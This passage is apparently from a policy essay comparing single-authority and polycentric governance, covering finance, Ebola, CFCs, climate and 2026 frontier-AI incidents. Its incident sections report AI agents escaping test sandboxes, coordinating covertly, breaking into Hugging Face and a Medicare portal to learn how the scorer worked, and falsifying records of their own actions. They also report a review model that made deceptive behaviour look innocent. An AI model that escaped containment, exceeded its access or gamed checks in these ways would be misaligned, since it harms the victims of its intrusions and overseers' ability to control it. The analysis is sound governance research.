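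Having many centers limited the damage when the United States, the strongest one, reversed its climate policies. A system that relied on Washington alone would have lost much more. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of projected improvement. In its article on the report, Carbon Brief wrote that lower emissions in other countries were likely to outweigh the American policy reversals in the coming years.

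The world has never had a central authority for the climate, so no one can observe what one would have achieved. The nearest thing was the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries from 2008. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. An authority with real power over emissions would have had more effect, but the governments that failed to cut emissions would have had to create it and obey it. The record contradicts the conventional theory's prediction that nobody will act without an outside enforcer, but it does not support the hope that separate efforts will be sufficient.

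### The four cases together

| Case | Who was responsible | Who noticed | Who pooled the information | Who could act | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American finance before 2008 | Nobody, for the system as a whole | Individual regulators, from 1998 | A working group that left out some supervisors | Congress and several agencies, each in part | 10 years from first warning to crisis, 12 to a new law |
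| Ebola, 2014 | The WHO | Guinean health workers and MSF | The WHO | Governments, with the WHO to declare an emergency | 3 months to identify, over 4 more to declare an emergency |
| CFC-11 | Governments under the Montreal Protocol | Scientists at monitoring stations | Research networks and the treaty's meetings | Mainly China | 5 or 6 years to notice, about 1 to reduce emissions |
| Climate | No body that could enforce cuts | Scientists, widely by the 1980s | A UN scientific panel, from 1988 | Nearly 200 governments | Nearly 40 years, and emissions have not clearly begun to fall |

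In each case, someone outside the most powerful body warned of the threat early. Noticing the threat was rarely the slowest step, except with CFC-11, where the people causing the harm were hiding it. Responses were not reliably quick, whether or not the threat had an owner.

These four cases can't isolate the effect of ownership because they differ in too many other ways. Ebola killed people within weeks, while carbon dioxide does harm over decades. Replacing CFC-11 was cheap compared with replacing coal and oil. These differences could explain the results even if ownership made no difference. The cases are also famous, which usually means something went badly wrong, so they leave out dangers that a regulator or a network dealt with quietly.

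The length of the warning before the financial crisis also depends on where the count starts. It was ten years from Born's question about derivatives in 1998, but 14 months from Goldman's demand for collateral in 2007. People remember Born because she turned out to be right, but few have counted the officials who predicted a crash that never came.

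## How AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and stopped

No single authority oversees all frontier AI (the most capable models), but many bodies monitor some part of it. As of December 2026, these bodies differ most in what they can stop.

### Who can inspect and who can halt

The developers see the most. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can read what a model writes during a test and stop the test. Nobody outside the company can do either without its permission.

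Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, examine what a company agrees to show them. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also rely mostly on companies' agreement. Both can publish a warning, but neither can order a company to do anything.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models, fine developers and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for a first report. Developers have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for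 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

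Federal agencies have no comparable law to enforce, because Congress has not passed any of the bills to create a federal AI regulator. The Federal Trade Commission can still use its general power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices.

| Who watches | What they may inspect | What developers must tell them | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | Everything on the company's systems | Whatever company policy requires | Any test, training run or release |
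| Outside evaluators | What the company agrees to show | Only what a contract provides | Nothing |
| National institutes | Public models, and others by agreement | Little, unless by agreement | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | Serious incidents | A model's availability in the EU |
| California | Mainly what developers must report or publish | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly, but it can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
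| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Nothing routinely | Unfair or deceptive practices, through an order or a lawsuit |
| Courts | Evidence in a case | Nothing until someone sues | Whatever the law allows them to forbid |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The best-documented incident of the year began inside OpenAI, which had full authority over the systems that caused it. In July, the company ran a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The agents worked in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these began leaving each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

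Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board and 700 in the attack. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

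OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behavior well before the break-in. The table combines the company's account with that of Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 alert |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, and saw the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
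| July 5 | OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained control of a server | They took it offline and fixed some weaknesses, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| About July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Its security team cut off the attackers' network access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were | It published a warning and said it had told law enforcement |
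| July 19 | OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own network | It began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers |

OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what was going on. Its staff noticed something each time, but did not see that the incidents were connected. The alert in June was also easy to explain away, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

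This counts against the single-owner assumption, because OpenAI had both the mandate and the power to deal with its own agents. A defender could reply that nobody inside OpenAI owned the problem, since one team saw the message board in May and other people handled the outage in July. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because its plan of action includes a more centralized process for responding to incidents. But a company is small compared with a government, and if its departments couldn't connect the signals, a large central agency might not either.

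Hugging Face knew far less about the agents but recognized an attack within about four days of the first hostile action. As the victim, it had a strong reason to look for one. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system used AI models to pick out unusual events, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion.

OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came from separate activity in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company learned what its agents had done a week after the attack. If the agents had stopped at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

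### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

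Hugging Face and OpenAI made this exchange without needing a central office to order it. Each company held records the other lacked, and once they compared them, they found the match in less than a day. Both had a strong motive to cooperate, since Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it and OpenAI needed to know how far its agents had gone.

A full account took longer. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies pressed for details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July. OpenAI described the incident at a security conference on August 5 and published its report on August 26. Forlini found that report less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

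Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. If every capable model had had the same restrictions, all of them would have been unusable for the same reason, a common-cause failure.

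Wijk and colleagues needed AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary made plainly deceptive behavior look innocent. They saw no sign that it was lying, but could not rule this out. Even without lying, a model that shares habits of reasoning with the agents it reviews is not an independent check on them.

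### How independent the outside inquiry was

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier behavior in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own network or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

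Readers of the forum LessWrong criticized these terms in comments on the version of the report posted there, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One called the team and its scope far too small. Another argued against calling the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. A third offered a partial defense, pointing out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved inadequate.

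The investigators themselves wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The inquiry still gave outsiders a first detailed account of how the agents organized themselves and why they joined in, and it corrected the common belief that the agents were after an answer key. But it couldn't establish whether OpenAI had responded well, because that was outside its scope.

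The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The proposal would depend on companies agreeing to it, unlike American air crash investigations, which are run by a public board with its own legal powers.

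### An Australian breach that took months to report

Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but the Australian government learned of one only when it was told. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

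It isn't clear how much of the delay was OpenAI's choice. After July, the company reviewed millions of records of its models' past behavior and found further incidents, so it may have discovered the June breach some time after it happened. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents beyond Hugging Face, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

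The new reporting laws would probably have done little to help the Australians. California's law requires developers to report to California, and the EU's requires them to report to European authorities. Neither requires a developer to tell a foreign government or company that the developer's agents have broken into its systems, although data breach laws may in some cases.

These duties also begin only when a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20. The deadline would have been July 25 under the European code, which allows five days, and August 4 under the Californian law, which allows 15, but OpenAI went public on July 21. These deadlines would not have shortened the eight weeks in which the company had signs of the incident but misread them.

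Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was even reportable in California. The act counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. Without such harm or a catastrophe, an incident is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, but mainly to fool an automated scorer.

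The research model responsible for most of the attack was also never meant for release, and the EU's act mainly covers models on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, covers the models it has released but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases." Companies may therefore have the weakest duty to report on unreleased models, which may also be the ones they understand least.

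### Who stopped the agents

Companies did nearly all the work of stopping the incidents. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last hostile action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Luck may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, but did not know why.

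OpenAI then removed the hacking test from its systems and shut down the family of research models involved. Staff reported this complete by July 23. Although the company had full authority over the models, it did not know another version was running until July 29, when it found that version and shut it down.

In late July OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had also judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own policy committed it to pausing development. That commitment seems to have had some effect, even though no outsider could enforce it.

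The first set of improvements was not enough. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot, which OpenAI reported five days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared.

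OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Campbell (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that such models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new arrangements on November 18, including a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts the output if the system itself breaks down.

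Those 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to intervene. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew which test the alert came from and could presumably have stopped it, but on-call staff judged that this wasn't necessary, so a faster switch would have made no difference. Under another of the new measures, a job stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This will interrupt some harmless work, as also happens when any one of three watchers can halt an activity, but OpenAI can restart a training run more easily than it can undo a break-in.

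All of this is a single center policing itself. The company can act within seconds, which no regulator could do, but it also decides when to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. These documents would give outsiders something definite to check, though OpenAI called fully rigorous ones an aspiration.

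### A pause by one company

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't follow its example in August. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in support. Both companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," and neither stopped development altogether.

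Anthropic had trouble too, though it may have been right about its safeguards, in which case it had no reason to stop work to repair them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted attacks in 19 instances. The institute was useful because it tested models from competing companies, which rarely inspect each other's.

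A company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI's extra monitoring raises the computing cost of development by about 20%, and a pause gives rivals time to catch up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's proposal that developers adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Every company would then know what its rivals had to do. If companies mainly fear being the only one to slow down, the proposal could work much like the West Basin interim agreement, which bound nobody until 80% had signed.

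The proposal doesn't say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. This is a serious omission, because Barrett and Dannenberg's players kept their promises when they knew the threshold and broke them when they didn't. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text as a common measure, alongside other tests. This tracks how capable a model is, but not how near anyone is to a disaster.

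### Evaluators inside the companies

The other main development of the autumn was closer contact between developers and their evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

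OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal for a study of a model still in training, though it does little harm to a study of an old one.

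Embedded staff may hear about something like the May message board before it does damage, whereas Wijk and colleagues arrived afterward. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a regulator that can punish a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. Even a regulator with those powers can fail to pay attention, as Britain's Financial Services Authority did with Northern Rock.

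METR now works inside both companies, so it could spot a pattern that neither would see alone, if its agreements let it use at one what it has learned at the other. Its blind spots will also affect both, so OpenAI's use of four groups with different methods is probably more useful than four teams from a single group would be. Transluce reported the possible attack on the cryptocurrency exchange before OpenAI announced its agreement with Transluce. It would be a loss if evaluators with inside access became less willing to publish what they find from outside.

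### The dismissals at OpenAI

Formal agreements work only if employees feel free to talk to the evaluators. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

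The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something the company has a legitimate reason to protect. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three disclosed and what the policies allowed. Whoever was right, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, many will say less, and the evaluator will learn mainly what managers choose to pass on.

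California's act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't extend to reports made to METR, which is a private organization.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Public authorities acted later. In the summer, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. California sued OpenAI on November 16, nearly four months after the company accepted responsibility for the break-in. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*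 (2026) described the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Neither step could have stopped the agents, and it would be unfair to judge a court by its speed in an emergency. Their value is in influencing what companies do next. In California's lawsuit, a court could set a standard of care, as Varian recommends in his model of computer security. Subpoenas can also obtain internal records that an invited evaluator has no right to see, including those on how OpenAI handled its early warnings.

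Legal pressure may make companies more secretive. OpenAI's own publications supply much of the public evidence about its failures, and a company that expects every admission to appear in a lawsuit may admit less. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because a company can't avoid liability by staying silent, but it helps only with incidents that the law covers and the company has noticed.

### Break-ins and slower changes

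The known incidents also give a distorted picture of how common such events are. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will appear to have more failures than one that doesn't look. OpenAI's long list is therefore poor evidence that its rivals were safer.

A break-in is also relatively easy to notice and trace. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, stolen credentials to compare, and a server name that led back to one company, which could then turn the agents off. The record is fairly good evidence of how people notice such events and tell each other about them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a gradual loss of control, in which thousands of organizations might each hand over a few more decisions to AI without anyone breaking a rule or setting off an alarm.

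## Arguments about whether many authorities could catch a gradual loss of control over AI

If people were slowly losing control of their institutions to AI, the signs would appear in payrolls, loan files and legislation more than in server logs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggested measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggested tracking how complex laws have become, because people lose influence over laws they can't understand. No existing agency is well placed to collect all these figures.

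### The case that they could

Statistics offices, bank supervisors, courts and election officials each see a part of society that the others don't. An AI safety institute can test a model thoroughly without learning that insurers now act on the model's recommendations without reading them, while a labor inspector might hear about it from the insurers' clerks.

Many authorities may also be harder to capture than one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) made this point in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, but added that having many forums can favor the powerful, because large companies and rich countries can send people to all of them. The difficulty of capture also depends a lot on the voting rule. If any one of five agencies can block a practice, a company has to win over all five, but if all five must agree to block it, the company has to win over only one.

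A single owner could become a danger. Mehta (2026) warned in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a government office with detailed reports from every AI laboratory could use them to spy on the companies or to punish those out of political favor. This matters more for gradual loss of control than for most threats, because the fear is that powerful institutions will stop answering to people.

A single owner for the threat may also never exist. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued in 2026 that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Comparing many imperfect authorities with an ideal world regulator is therefore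 a little unfair.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) concluded that cooperation should start wherever it can, whether within one country, between two allies or in one industry. The participants would need compatible procedures but not identical rules, and could link their arrangements as trust grew. Mengesha argued that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, since institutions need time to learn. This argument is convincing for warnings and shared data, which are useful even if only three countries take part, but less so for restraint, because the work that three countries give up may move to a fourth.

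Separate bodies seem to be moving in the same direction. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, NATO and the G20. The bodies disagreed about methods but had similar priorities, such as data protection, retraining workers and making automated decisions accountable. Turobov called the result "distributed resilience," because other channels stay open when a dispute blocks one of them. But policy documents are poor evidence of what anyone has done, and gradual loss of control is not among the priorities Turobov listed. Bodies with similar priorities may also overlook the same problems.

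### How much of this comes from Ostrom

Writers on AI often mention Elinor Ostrom, but few use her theory in detail. Mengesha cites her twice in passing, on making commitments in advance and on polycentric governance as an alternative to a global agreement. Turobov's case for distributed governance does not mention her. *The Digital Gorilla* derives its polycentric design from federalism and the separation of powers. It treats advanced AI as a fourth power in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and proposes that each check the others. This design presupposes a liberal democracy, so it offers little guidance on restraining AI in countries without one.

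Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues at length from Ostrom's work, using her eight design principles to classify arrangements in which communities share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy. In a data cooperative, for example, members decide together who may train a model on their records. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges obstacles, including free-riding and the small number of firms and states that control the most powerful computers. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, builds the principles into a mathematical model of companies that employ both people and AI agents. In the model, rules such as graduated penalties change what each agent gains by cooperating, and companies with better rules tend to spread.

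Both papers make serious use of the theory of polycentric governance, but for other purposes. A community can run its data cooperative well while the institutions around it hand over one decision after another to AI. The case that polycentric governance could catch a gradual loss of control therefore still rests mostly on analogy with fisheries, canals and police departments.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

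The analogy is easier to judge one principle at a time. It fits the few companies that build the most capable models better than the millions of organizations that use them.

| Design principle | Companies that build frontier AI | Organizations that hand decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Mostly met, since there are few companies and regulators can name them | Not met, since almost any organization can delegate decisions |
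| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly met, since the largest developers have the heaviest duties | Not met, since the organization gains and the loss spreads to everyone |
| A say for the people affected | Mostly not met, since companies make the main decisions | Partly met, through elections, unions and professional bodies |
| Accountable monitors | Partly met, by evaluators who work on terms the companies help set | Hardly met, since few bodies count delegated decisions |
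| Penalties that start low and rise | Partly met, in the EU and some American states | Rarely met |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met, since disputes mostly go to court | Partly met, where tribunals hear individual complaints |
| Recognition of the right to make rules | Disputed, especially between Washington and the states | Mostly met, since professions and local governments make many rules |
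| Nested layers | Partly met, with no binding global layer | Partly met, with no binding global layer |

The case in the right-hand column looks much more like Hardin's open pasture than like a well-run canal. A company that lets AI decide on loans keeps the savings, while society as a whole bears any loss of human control. The poor result doesn't prove that polycentric governance would fail there, because nobody knows how many of the principles a system needs.

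Garrido-Merchán thought that giving people a say is the principle that most distinguishes a commons from a company or a regulator. Frontier AI is especially weak on this principle. Voters can influence the laws that developers must follow, but they have no direct say in what a laboratory trains next.

Polycentric governance is more promising for AI developers, since a small group of companies could in principle adopt common monitoring and penalties. But governing developers well would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control, because organizations could keep handing decisions to existing models even if every developer stopped improving them.

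### Why the watchers might weaken together

Cihon and colleagues saw an advantage in having many institutions because the whole system fails only if all its parts break or stop adapting at once. Kulveit and colleagues described how that could happen.

On this view, institutions serve people partly because they need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments rely on police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, people's deliberate actions also lose force. Voting has less effect, and strikes achieve little because employers can manage without the strikers.

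Nearly all of society's watchers depend on institutions needing people. A union can make an employer listen because it can stop work. A newspaper needs readers with money, and a regulator's warning matters because voters can punish a government that ignores it. If institutions stop needing people, all these watchers weaken for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure. They might still see the danger, but nobody would have to act on their warnings, and adding more watchers of the same kind would not help.

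Kulveit and colleagues gave three answers to the natural objection that the economy, the state and culture keep each other in check. One is that their influence on each other can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to sway lawmakers and public opinion.

Another argument is that using one system to fix a problem in another can shift the burden onto the first. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still afford food, but they now depend on the government for their income, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. A general strike would be a disaster for a government that raises 80% of its money from people's wages and purchases, but one that raises 80% from a few AI companies could withstand it. A milder form of this already exists in some oil-rich states,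 where governments funded by oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers.

Their remaining answer is that the incentives to adopt AI operate in all three systems at once, so people could lose control of AI without anyone planning it.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) added that institutions lose the ability to look ahead. Each visible crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention, until nobody is left who knows how to do prevention work. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to contest decisions fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge decisions and guaranteeing attention for high-impact issues delayed this to 25 to 35 years but didn't prevent it. No society has been through this process, so the figures depend on the simulations' assumptions and illustrate the argument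 without adding much evidence for it.

The most serious objection to relying on many authorities is that they all depend on a common source of power, but this is at least as serious an objection to relying on one. A national AI agency gets its budget and powers from the same government that, in this scenario, no longer needs its citizens. Concentrating authority in the state is also what Kulveit and colleagues meant by shifting the burden. Someone who accepts their argument has good reason to doubt every human institution, and more reason to doubt a single authority than several.

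The tobacco example also shows that influence between institutions can repair damage as well as spread it, at least while people still have votes and earnings. Scientists, courts and states outside the industry's control eventually restrained it, though only after decades and a great many deaths. In 1998, after state attorneys general had sued them one after another, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion.

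Timing matters because the watchers would not all lose their power at once, and Kulveit and colleagues believed that people could still intervene. Sahoo proposes remedies meant to protect the watchers while they are strong. They include prevention budgets that can't be diverted to a crisis, some decisions that people must always deliberate on themselves, and barriers that stop economic power from buying political influence. These measures would make institutions more independent of one another, and so less likely to fail together. They would also be expensive, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals.

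### Rivals, thresholds and speed

Kulveit and colleagues made the same point about restraint in general. If some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to protect their citizens' influence, countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. Rules that limit AI also become more tempting to evade as they become more costly to follow. They concluded that such limits would probably be stopgaps, and that they would need international coordination to succeed.

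Chatham House thought this coordination nearly impossible under present conditions. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Governments also find it hard to agree on basic facts, and companies have commercial reasons to keep those facts private. Chatham House expected lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis had made inaction worse than cooperation. If that is right, a gradual loss of control is about the worst case, because it might never produce such a crisis.

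The American position has changed since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. A voluntary pact would therefore leave out the leading maker of AI chips and one of the largest developers.

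Nobody knows where the danger threshold lies. Kulveit and colleagues listed this as a question for research, along with how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence. Mengesha wrote that AI safety in general has the same weakness, and cited Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute to avoid the danger. One reply is that authorities can agree on a conventional limit, as drivers accept a speed limit although no crash begins at exactly that speed. But a speed limit can work because the police enforce it. The players in the experiments also proposed targets and made pledges, and they broke their pledges when the real danger point was uncertain.

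Speed is a problem for every arrangement. Mehta noted that AI's capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while the credit cycles that bank supervisors deal with last years. Negotiations get slower as more parties join. In Cihon and colleagues' example, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38% in talks that began in 1986. A gradual loss of control might unfold over decades and leave time to negotiate, but the adoption of AI could also outpace the negotiations. Authorities can avoid much of the delay by agreeing beforehand what they will do, which is the main attraction of the mixed designs.

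### A registry of plans made in advance

Mengesha observed that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little guidance on what everyone should do if prevention fails. Mengesha proposed a Scenario Response Registry, for which an independent panel with rotating members would choose a set of dangerous scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would then each file a plan in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

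A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a hospital group might plan to switch to a backup model if its usual one misbehaved, while the cloud company that hosts the backup planned to shut down every model in the same emergency. Each plan makes sense alone, so only someone who read both would see the conflict.

Organizations with good plans could get lighter regulation or better access to public contracts and computing resources. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan was met. The bond would have to be large. If acting costs a company $40 million and there is only a 50% chance that anyone could prove it had failed to act, then with a bond of less than $80 million it is cheaper, on average, to break the promise.

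The registry would help most by letting organizations share what they know about each other's intentions and agree on a response before they are under pressure. Others would still largely have to detect the problems, and without bonds or legal duties, the registry could do little to bind an organization that changes its mind. Mengesha acknowledged that organizations might file plans they could not carry out, and that a full set of plans could create false confidence. A slow decline in human control is also hard to define as a trigger for a response. One of the paper's examples, psychological harm emerging in vulnerable groups, is slow, but others, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, are closer to emergencies.

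### An early-warning system modeled on bank supervision

Mehta's design borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A committee sets the Basel standards and each country's supervisors enforce them, so banking already combines a common framework with many authorities. Mehta would apply a similar system to the AI that companies use internally.

One layer would handle warnings. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was avoiding oversight. A national coordinator would sort the reports and pass each to a standing group of specialists, who would already have instructions for the first steps. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick getting past two companies' safeguards within one reporting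 period.

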